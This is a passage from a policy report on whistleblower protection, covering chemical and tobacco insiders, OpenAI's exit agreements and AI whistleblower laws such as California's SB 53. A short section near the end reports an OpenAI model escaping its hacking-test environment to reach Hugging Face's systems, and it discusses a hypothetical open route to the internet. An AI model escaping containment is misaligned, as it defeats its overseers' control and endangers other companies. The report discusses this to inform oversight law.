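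EPA was meanwhile planning to replace its rule on how it evaluates the risks of existing chemicals (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*). It also delayed a rule that requires manufacturers to report information on PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA and GenX. On 5 August the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to bring the reporting deadline forward. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican who supported it (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

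The following week, a group of more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). They argued that the changes would expose children to more toxic chemicals.

Funding may be the most urgent issue for public access to risk evidence. EPA blamed a lack of money for the three years of missing reports, and its authority to charge companies fees under TSCA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The House and Senate drafts both included a renewal. In November the Democrats won control of both houses from January 2027. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees in its last weeks but would probably leave larger changes to TSCA alone.

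## Tobacco and chemical insiders who disclosed evidence

TSCA can make a study public only if EPA has it. When a company withholds a study, an employee who has seen it may be the only person who can disclose it. In the 1990s, several people disclosed evidence that cigarette companies had withheld, without a whistleblower law to protect them. TSCA has given chemical workers some protection since 1977, but they have only 30 days after retaliation to file a complaint.

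### DeNoble and Mele's rats

In 1980 Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company hoped to find a substitute that would act on the brain like nicotine without straining the heart. DeNoble's sworn testimony in the federal racketeering case, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, describes the experiments he ran at the laboratory with Paul Mele.

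In the main experiment, rats could press two levers, one that did nothing and one that injected nicotine into a vein. They pressed the nicotine lever more often and kept doing so for as long as it delivered the drug. Rats given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not, but rats given hexamethonium, which blocks those effects only outside the brain, kept pressing. So the rats were pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on the brain. Earlier researchers had used food to get rats to take nicotine, which made it hard to tell whether the animals wanted the drug itself.

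The results did not prove that nicotine is addictive. DeNoble called it a weak reinforcer in rats, meaning that they will work for it, but not as hard as for cocaine. The rats' behaviour also did not change when he took the nicotine away, and this was the only one of his findings that Philip Morris encouraged him to publish.

The company at first approved the lever paper. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it and planned to print it in September 1983, but in July DeNoble's managers told him to withdraw it. He had already presented the work to executives in New York, one of whom asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". That November the company's president visited the laboratory with a lawyer and asked whether the result meant that nicotine was addictive. The lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. On 5 April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory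 and had him kill the rats. According to DeNoble, the company said it did this because his work contradicted the industry's position in court.

Both men had signed confidentiality agreements, and DeNoble's had no expiry date. In 1985 he asked permission to publish, and Philip Morris refused. The next year he and Mele presented some of the research at two conferences anyway and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology*. A company lawyer wrote after each conference and, in the second letter, threatened action over any further breach. One paper had already gone to press, but DeNoble withdrew the other, the lever paper, for the second time.

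Steve Parrish, a senior vice-president, defended the secrecy by saying that every industrial laboratory hides its work from competitors, as the Roanoke Times (1994) reported. DeNoble accepted that a company may hold back a product or wait for a patent, but argued that these results had nothing to do with a product. His argument is sound for the lever paper but weaker for his work on acetaldehyde, another component of smoke. Rats responded more strongly to nicotine and acetaldehyde together than the separate results predicted, and executives discussed using the best ratio of the two in a new cigarette. That finding had commercial value, and outside scientists were probably less likely to discover it themselves.

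The lever paper was never completely secret, because DeNoble had sent a draft to Jack Henningfield, who later led research at the National Institute on Drug Abuse. In March 1994 David Kessler, the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a House subcommittee about the study. The subcommittee's chairman, Henry Waxman, released copies six days later. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), Philip Morris denied suppressing the research and pointed out that it had never sought an injunction. DeNoble had withdrawn the paper each time the company objected, so the company had little need for one.

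William Campbell, the company's chief executive, had a better argument when he testified on 14 April. According to the transcript on Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, he said that DeNoble had published two related papers and five abstracts, that other scientists had shown nicotine to be reinforcing by 1981, and that Henningfield had cited the unpublished manuscript in 1984. Experts quoted in the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* thought the paper would have been the first and best of its kind. DeNoble acknowledged at least three earlier rat studies, which makes "first" doubtful, but his method was cleaner. Withdrawing the paper in 1983 may therefore have done less damage to the science than Waxman suggested. But Campbell was still telling the public that smoking was not addictive.

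At the same hearing, the executives reluctantly agreed to hand over their animal research. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that when one refused to include trade secrets, Waxman's subcommittee threatened him with a subpoena. Philip Morris released DeNoble and Mele from their agreements, and they testified on 28 April. DeNoble had found a new job within a week or two of losing his laboratory, so he suffered less financially than later whistleblowers. But no law had protected him or Mele when they tried to publish in 1986.

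### Merrell Williams's copies

In 1988 the Louisville law firm Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs hired Merrell Williams as a paralegal. According to the Ramsey Law Library, he earned $9 an hour reviewing papers to help defend the cigarette company Brown & Williamson against injured smokers. He secretly copied thousands of pages. Williams had heart trouble, which he blamed on cigarettes, and in late 1992 he gave a box of the copies to a lawyer.

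The papers included confidential research reports and memos between industry lawyers. *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), an analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, drew on these and documents from other sources. It found that between 1962 and 1984 employees of Brown & Williamson and its parent consistently regarded nicotine as the reason people smoked. In the early years, company officials wrote explicitly about addiction.

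The law firm sued Williams in September 1993. In May 1994, less than a month after the seven chief executives had testified, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages from a sender who gave his name as Mr. Butts. Waxman's subcommittee and several news organisations also had papers, and Brown & Williamson wanted them back.

Judge Greene (1994) recounts in *Maddox v. Williams* that the company obtained subpoenas against Waxman, his colleague Ron Wyden and several media companies. He quashed those against the congressmen under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about their legislative work. An appeals court agreed the next year, in an opinion by Judge Silberman. The company also lost in Virginia, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press,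 when a court refused to make *USA Today* hand over its documents because the company had not shown that it needed them.

The courts protected people who had received the papers, but the man who copied them still had to defend himself. The lawyer Alan Morrison, who had founded a public-interest law group with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, joined his defence, according to the Online Archive of California.

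The Ramsey Law Library says one could call Williams the hero behind the later tobacco settlements, or call his conduct the ultimate violation of attorney-client privilege. That charge is serious, because people cannot get honest legal advice if their lawyers' staff may publish what they say. It is less persuasive for scientific reports that Brown & Williamson had passed through its lawyers partly to keep the reports out of court. In the Associated Press' *Tobacco whistleblower dies in Mississippi* (2013), Mike Moore, who sued the industry as Mississippi's attorney general, credited Williams with information that "changed the course" of events.

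### Jeffrey Wigand and the CBS interview

Jeffrey Wigand became Brown & Williamson's vice-president for research in January 1989, hoping to develop a safer cigarette. *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (Wigand, 2007) describes how he lost that hope. In September 1989, scientists from the company and its affiliates met in Vancouver and spoke openly about addiction and disease. J. K. Wells, the lawyer who had advised in 1986 on how to keep evidence from plaintiffs, cut the minutes from twelve pages to two and a half, although he had not attended the meeting.

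In 1992 Wigand saw a draft government report that classified coumarin, a flavouring the company still used in pipe tobacco, as a carcinogen. He urged the company to remove it. The company's president refused to do so until the laboratory found a substitute, because the change would affect taste and sales. Wigand put his objections in a memo, and he believes this was why the company fired him in March 1993.

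Six months later Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for disclosing his salary to another employee, which it said broke the secrecy clause in his contract. It stopped his severance pay and health insurance. Wigand had a daughter with a serious medical condition, so he signed a stricter agreement to get the insurance back. He could now discuss the company's internal affairs only if one of its lawyers was present or had approved his statements in advance.

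In early 1994 Wigand told Brown & Williamson, as the agreement required, that congressional staff had contacted him. He then received two anonymous calls threatening his daughters. That spring he watched his former boss swear to Congress that nicotine was not addictive, and in May he began secretly helping the FDA. He entered its offices under assumed names and explained cigarette design and tobacco chemistry to David Kessler's staff. In June 1995 Glantz asked him to check the Williams papers. They matched what he had seen at the company and included reports he had repeatedly asked for while he worked there. Two months later he gave an interview to CBS's *60 Minutes*.

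CBS did not broadcast the story because its lawyers feared a claim for tortious interference, which makes an outsider liable for inducing someone to break a contract. Showing that Wigand was telling the truth would not have been a complete defence, because the claim would have concerned his agreement. The American Journalism Review reports that CBS's general counsel stopped the story before the producer had finished checking it. In PBS's *Mike Wallace reflects on the 60 Minutes tobacco story controversy*, Wallace, the programme's correspondent, says that money was the only reason. Wigand points out that CBS's principal owners controlled the cigarette maker Lorillard and that Westinghouse was offering to buy the network.

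His evidence became public through a lawsuit instead. In November 1995 Mississippi, which was suing the industry, summoned him to give a deposition. Brown & Williamson asked courts in two states to stop it. Mississippi's Supreme Court allowed the deposition, and he testified even though a Kentucky court had ordered that he be held in contempt if he did. The Mississippi court sealed the transcript, but the *Wall Street Journal* obtained and published it in January 1996. CBS showed the interview only after that.

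Brown & Williamson was by now suing Wigand for theft of trade secrets, and its investigators had put together a 500-page dossier on him. The *Journal* examined the allegations and found "scant evidence" for them, according to the CBS transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). Wigand received death threats, and his wife told him she would seek a divorce. PBS reports that by June 1997 he was living on $30,000 a year as a science teacher, a tenth of his old salary. CBS had agreed to pay his legal costs, according to a radio report listed by History on Trial.

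Brown & Williamson's suit against Wigand ended on 20 June 1997, when 39 state attorneys general were close to a settlement with the industry. According to Wigand, they threatened to leave the talks unless the company dropped the case. He had no whistleblower law to invoke, but the states needed him as a witness and had the bargaining power to protect him.

### Kris Hansen's blood samples

Kris Hansen was a chemist at 3M, which made the PFOA that DuPont used. 3M also made a related compound, PFOS, for products such as the stain repellent Scotchgard. In 1997 her manager, Jim Johnson, asked her to explain an unexpected result from an outside laboratory. The laboratory had measured PFOS in factory workers' blood and compared it with blood from the American Red Cross. The Red Cross samples came from the general public and should have been free of PFOS, but they seemed to contain it too.

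At first, Hansen suspected a mistake. She repeated the tests, checked her equipment and tried blood from other suppliers, but still found the chemical. She then tested blood collected around the time of the Korean War, before 3M's products had spread widely, and found none. This was strong evidence that the contamination was real and recent.

Others at 3M had known about this result for two decades. In 1975 two university scientists had asked the company about a fluorine compound they had found in blood-bank samples, and 3M's own chemists had linked it to PFOS. Nobody told Hansen, who spent months establishing it again. 3M had therefore controlled who saw the evidence even among its own scientists.

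3M told the EPA in 1998 that it had found PFOS in the general public's blood. Hansen presented her work to the chief executive in 1999. She later recalled that managers then limited her to experiments they requested, and that company medical staff assured her the levels were harmless. She believed them and stayed at 3M until 2022. In 2024 she gave her account to the journalist Sharon Lerner, whose article appeared in ProPublica and *The New Yorker*.

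By then her disclosure could add little to what regulators knew about the chemical, but it did reveal how the company had treated the person who found it. Her colleague Richard Purdy, an environmental scientist, had acted much sooner. He resigned in March 1999 over the company's handling of PFOS and sent EPA a copy of his resignation letter. 3M announced in May 2000 that it would stop making the chemical. EPA was already asking questions, so his letter was not the only reason, but the agency received it before the decision was made.

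Hansen seems to have held back more because she trusted her superiors than because she feared them. Laws against retaliation do little for employees who have been persuaded that there is nothing to report.

### Scientists inside EPA

In the summer of 2021 Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher, Elyse Osterweil and William Irwin, four scientists who assessed new chemicals at EPA, complained to the agency's inspector general and to Congress. They were represented by PEER, which later sued over the missing substantial-risk reports. The scientists told The Intercept that managers had pressed them to make chemicals look safer than the evidence suggested. They said managers had sometimes deleted hazards such as cancer and miscarriage from assessments without the consent of the scientists who wrote them.

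These scientists worked for the federal government rather than a manufacturer, and no company secrecy contract stopped them from reporting misconduct. But TSCA restricted what they could reveal about individual products, because companies had claimed much of that information as confidential. The scientists could rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal employees, and the inspector general could investigate retaliation.

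In September 2024, three years after the complaint, the inspector general found that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists. The retaliation included poor performance reviews, the denial of an award and a reassignment. Supervisors had also called the scientists "piranhas" and "pot-stirrers". The inspector general asked EPA to take corrective action. The findings covered only the retaliation, not whether managers had improperly altered the assessments.

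### TSCA's 30-day limit

Section 23 of TSCA forbids an employer to fire or otherwise penalise an employee for starting a proceeding under the act, testifying in one, or helping to carry out the act's purposes. It also protects an employee who is about to do any of these things. The Department of Labor has generally read the section to cover complaints made inside the company. The section does not protect an employee who deliberately violates the act without the employer's direction.

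An employee has 30 days from the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor. If the doctor at the imaginary solvent plant tells EPA about the liver cases, and the plant informs her on 10 March that it will demote her, she must file by 9 April. If she first spends six weeks trying to change the managers' minds, she will probably lose her claim, however strong her evidence. Nuclear workers have 180 days under a similar law.

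OSHA investigates, and either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. An employee who wins can get the job back and recover lost pay, damages and legal costs. Section 23 does not cancel secrecy agreements, and its text does not mention disclosures to journalists.

EPA fired William Marcus, one of its toxicologists, in 1992 after he criticised the agency's handling of evidence that fluoride might cause cancer. He challenged the firing under TSCA and related environmental laws. The Department of Labor found that it was retaliation and in 1994 upheld an order to reinstate him and pay $50,000 in damages. TSCA requires the department to decide such cases within 90 days, but his took about 21 months.

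Few employees win so clearly. GAO reported in 2009 that employees got a favourable outcome in 21% of the retaliation complaints OSHA had handled in 2007, nearly always through a settlement. The figure covers all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforced, and TSCA cases were a small part of the total, so the success rate for TSCA complaints could be higher or lower. It also leaves out employees who missed the deadline because they did not know about it.

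### What brought the evidence out

Whistleblower law cannot explain the tobacco disclosures. TSCA does not treat tobacco products as chemical substances, so its ban on unfair dismissal, section 23, would not have helped DeNoble, Mele or Wigand. DeNoble and Mele had already lost their laboratory when they tried to publish without permission in 1986, and Wigand had lost his job before he spoke to the FDA. The companies then relied on secrecy agreements, which section 23 would have left in force even if it had covered tobacco.

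Journalists helped, but the threat of a lawsuit could stop them too. CBS held back its interview with Wigand until a newspaper had published his deposition. ABC, which had accused Philip Morris of spiking cigarettes with nicotine, apologised to settle a $10 billion libel suit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABC-Philip Morris Libel Suit Still Smolders*, the judge then ordered the return of thousands of pages of sealed company documents. Wigand had read Philip Morris's papers as an expert for ABC, and twelve years later a court order still barred him from discussing them.

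Public officials were harder to intimidate because they had legal powers that the companies' contracts did not limit. Waxman could threaten a subpoena, and Brown & Williamson could not force him to return the Williams papers. The FDA could take evidence in confidence and publish it later. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Tobacco Execs* reports that the agency released affidavits from three more former Philip Morris officials, one of whom said that the company routinely adjusted nicotine levels. Mississippi could require Wigand to testify despite his agreement.

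The insiders also made one another more credible. Brown & Williamson could not discredit its own memos by attacking Wigand's character, and Wigand could explain the memos and tell Glantz that they were authentic. PBS calls his deposition the most important evidence to come from inside the industry, but it might have been much easier to dismiss if the Williams papers had not appeared first.

Legal protection might still have brought the evidence out sooner. Wigand told Congress that he would probably have come forward after about a year at Brown & Williamson, around 1990, if he had been sure that his family would be safe. The public did not hear him until more than five years after that. His claim is believable because he signed the second secrecy agreement to keep his daughter's insurance, though he was testifying in support of a whistleblower bill and nobody can check what he would have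 done. The EPA scientists, who were protected by law, complained while they still worked at the agency. But they also had no company contract to fear, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

The famous cases are also a poor guide to how many people protection would help, because they include only people who spoke without it. The public waited 26 years for Joseph Bumgarner's account of the closed Reynolds laboratory, which came out only because of a lawsuit.

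## Nondisclosure agreements and whistleblower law at AI companies

Brown & Williamson stopped Jeffrey Wigand's health insurance until he signed a stricter secrecy agreement. Until 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, put similar pressure on departing employees. They could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, if they refused to sign its exit papers. These contained a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids people from revealing what they learned at a company, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them from criticising it.

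### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. He refused to sign the exit papers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, the equity made up 85% of his family's net worth.

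On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, wrote that an agreement she had seen forbade former OpenAI employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the NDA broke it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who signed therefore could not explain their silence. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, answered "no comment" when asked why he left.

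Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that the exit papers had mentioned the possibility and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, because executives sign many papers they have not read closely. But even if OpenAI never used the clause, it could still do much of its harm, because the threat alone can keep people quiet.

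OpenAI soon promised not to cancel vested equity and began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual. *OpenAI Fallout* notes that the company did not say it had contacted everyone. Outsiders could not easily check, because anyone the company had left out was still forbidden to say so.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses that barred criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They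 accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

The next month, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the commission about possible securities violations. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a company can break this rule even if its agreement never stopped a particular employee from reporting. If OpenAI's agreements did restrict reports to the SEC, Altman's point that the company had never enforced its equity clause would not answer the complaint.

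*The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm KKC, describes AI whistleblowers' agreements as illegal, but the firm represented those whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman that year about the alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs, according to Grassley's office.

### What companies promise now

Some developers have changed their policies. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns. The same month, Anthropic promised that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Being able to disclose the clause at least lets former employees explain why they are staying silent.

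But outsiders still depend on companies to publish their rules. In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Koch founded, was still campaigning for frontier developers to publish theirs.

California now requires some of what the letter requested. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell the board about all such reports every quarter. A manager therefore can't lawfully keep a report from the directors, as DuPont's managers might have done with the pregnancy results.

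The law does not say who should run the channel, so a company could assign it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom a report accuses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also notes that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. In a safety team of a dozen people, the technical details in a report might be enough to identify the person who wrote it.

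### A dismissal with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She denies discriminating against him.

The timing is suspicious, but it can't settle which account is true, because employers sometimes fire people for misconduct soon after those people have complained about something else. In California, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a legally protected report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows another reason.

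That presumption helps only if the report was legally protected. An executive who warns that a lawful product might harm children has not necessarily reported a violation of any law. SB 53 would probably not cover the harm she fears either, because it concerns weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control. A court might therefore never decide whether she was an honest whistleblower or OpenAI had a good reason to fire her.

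### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covered the EPA scientists, protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government. Laws that protect employees of private companies usually cover one kind of wrongdoing or one industry, such as shareholder fraud or toxic chemicals. Most state laws protect only people who report lawbreaking.

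This leaves a large gap for AI, because legislatures have written few rules about what a developer must do before it trains or tests a model. An employee might have good evidence that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, yet be unable to name a law the company has broken. Philip Morris likewise broke no obvious law when it discovered that rats would work to get nicotine.

Whistleblower laws in some other industries do not have this gap. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that all three let employees and contractors report safety hazards before anyone gets hurt, whether or not the hazard is illegal. California's health care law extends whistleblower protection to patients.

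### California's catastrophic threshold

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a manager with authority to deal with it. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, gave employees of AI companies more kinds of violations to report. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can now report it to the state attorney general. The scientists who watched cigarette executives deny that smoking was addictive had no comparable protection.

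The act also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether the term covers most people whose work involves safety and security or only a small team that deals with catastrophes.

The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a human directs with a model's help does not qualify, however many people it harms.

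Early drafts protected all employees, contractors, directors and corporate officers. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the governor had commissioned, had also recommended covering contractors and third parties. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed protection for most of these people and limited what those still covered could report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people involved.

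Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies feared bad publicity and exposure of their trade secrets. He thought that protecting too many people would lead to more misuse of the law. This is a reason to limit where people can take information, but a weak reason to exclude contractors. A contractor who tests AI models for dangerous abilities may know more about those abilities than an employee in sales.

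SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a violation such as a false safety statement. The San Francisco Public Press is therefore too pessimistic when it also states that the act gives no protection before harm occurs. The newspaper seems to have treated the act's definition of a critical safety incident, most of which requires actual harm, as a list of everything that staff may report.

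Retaliation can still be cheap for a company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that covered employees can seek damages, a court order and their lawyers' fees. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Under the act, a large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

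It isn't certain which companies the act covers. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known examples, and that only OpenAI was also known to exceed the revenue threshold. But the San Francisco Public Press describes Anthropic as subject to the law. Companies do not always publish how much computation they use, so an employee may know that the law applies before the public does.

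### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York passed an AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 but relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect staff. That law covers current and former employees, as well as contractors. They need only reasonably believe that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and significant harm to one person can be enough. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has used a similar standard since January 2025, though it generally excludes independent contractors.

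The European Union protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Its whistleblower directive generally covers only reports of breaches of EU law. Since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. So an employee who reports a danger that the company has not dealt with properly may also be reporting a breach.

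The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, nine months before the legal protection began. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. The EU also protects people who go to the press, but only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employer could not enforce an NDA against someone who made a protected report.

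| Law or bill | Who can report a danger | Dangers that need not break a law | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
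| New York | Employees, former employees, contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, supervisors | Reinstatement, lost pay, punitive damages in some cases |
| Illinois | Employees | Substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Government, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| European Union | Staff, contractors and others with a work connection | Generally none, but the AI Act makes some unmanaged risks a breach | Company channels, authorities, sometimes the public | Compensation under national law; the employer must disprove retaliation |
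| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, former employees, contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security | Managers, regulators, attorney general, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

Employees would generally have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, compared with 30 days under the Toxic Substances Control Act. They would have to show only that the report was a contributing factor in how the company treated them.

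The bill's definition of danger is weak because it protects a person who reports a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, so the employee may have to prove both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to pass the bill, point out that the corresponding law for government employees has no such requirement. Under the bill, a company could answer almost any complaint by showing that it had taken some step in response, such as setting up a working group.

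The remedy also fits the industry badly. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity, double back pay for one lost year would be about $1.1 million with equity included and $557,000 without it. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity, and US courts have not settled the question. Many engineers also depend on their employer for a visa, which the bill would not protect.

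In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress passes this bill almost every year, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate version had passed committee but not the full Senate (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

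The defence bill was still before Congress on 17 November, when the former congressman Todd Tiahrt urged members to pass it without provisions that might harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt (2026), *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The whistleblower amendment was therefore still a proposal going into the last weeks of the session, and protected no one yet. Grassley's separate bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take office in January 2027.

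### An engineer and an unsafe test environment

In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing the model's hacking abilities. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking containment rules in a federal AI bill. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who had reported the danger beforehand.

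Suppose an engineer at the imaginary AI developer maintains a similar test environment. She discovers that a server used to install software could give the model a route to the internet. She believes the model might break into other companies' computers and cause perhaps $40 million in damage. Her manager agrees to fix the server, but only after the new model's release. She considers telling the government.

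In California, she may count as a covered employee because she manages one of the risks, and an autonomous cyberattack is on the act's list. But she probably cannot use the provision on catastrophic risk, because $40 million is far below the $1 billion threshold and she has no reason to expect 50 deaths or serious injuries.

She has a better chance if the company is a large developer and has promised in its published safety framework to isolate models during dangerous tests. Leaving the route open would then violate SB 53, and she could report it whatever her job. But if the company has promised only "appropriate security measures", she may have nothing specific to report. The company therefore has a reason to keep its promises vague, since their wording partly determines whether its staff are protected.

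In New York, a worker who reports a flaw in an AI model must connect it to public health or safety. Purely financial losses might not be enough, but evidence that the model could access a hospital's computers would help her case considerably. She doesn't need to show that the company broke a promise or estimate the damage in dollars. The same requirements apply in Illinois if she is an employee rather than an independent contractor.

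An employee of an AI company in Europe can tell the EU's AI Office that the company has violated the AI Act by failing to assess or reduce a serious risk. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same report through the EU channel, but might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

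Under the proposed federal act, she could go to a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress, and could base her report on a danger to national security as well as to public safety. The company would probably argue that its plan to fix the server was an appropriate response. She would answer that the dangerous test was due to happen before the repair. She might win, but she would have to decide whether to report before knowing the outcome.

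Evaluators at an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with the developer may see the same flaws as the developer's employees. But SB 53 does not cover these evaluators, and they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer under the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with written permission to use a non-public AI system. That change seems worth making, since a developer can punish evaluators by ending their access.

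### What a narrower agreement would protect

The engineer's report shows why AI companies need some secrecy. If she described the flaw on social media, an attacker could exploit it before the company repaired the server. A competitor might also learn from the files she attached as evidence how the company trains its models, and other files could contain customers' private messages. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is reasonable when staff can send documents to anyone.

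OpenAI's exit agreements went far beyond keeping useful information from competitors. They imposed a lifetime ban on criticizing the company, which covered opinions and public facts that no competitor could use. They also banned departing employees from mentioning the agreement, which served only to keep the agreement secret.

A narrower contract could forbid staff to give source code, model weights, training methods, customer data or unrepaired security flaws to competitors, journalists or the public. It would also state that employees may report dangers and suspected violations to regulators, law enforcement and Congress without the company's permission, and it would not make equity depend on silence. Gitau and colleagues would put part of this into the federal bill by copying the SEC's approach and forbidding agreements that staff could reasonably understand as a ban on reporting. This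 matters because an employee who reads a broad NDA may not know that a court would refuse to enforce it.

A regulator can also keep a report confidential. California's *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a competitor cannot get the engineer's evidence through a records request. That answers much of the companies' objection to protecting more people. But the exemption also means that the public may learn nothing unless the attorney general acts, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when the danger involves no legal violation.

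## Repeating a risk finding when the product is withheld: patented seeds and AI models

Outsiders could show that smoking caused disease because anyone could buy cigarettes and test them, and a company that disliked the result could not stop another laboratory from repeating the test. Repetition matters because a single study can be wrong, by accident or because somebody wanted a particular answer. The usual check is independent replication, in which people the maker neither employs nor controls repeat the study, and they need access to the product to do it.

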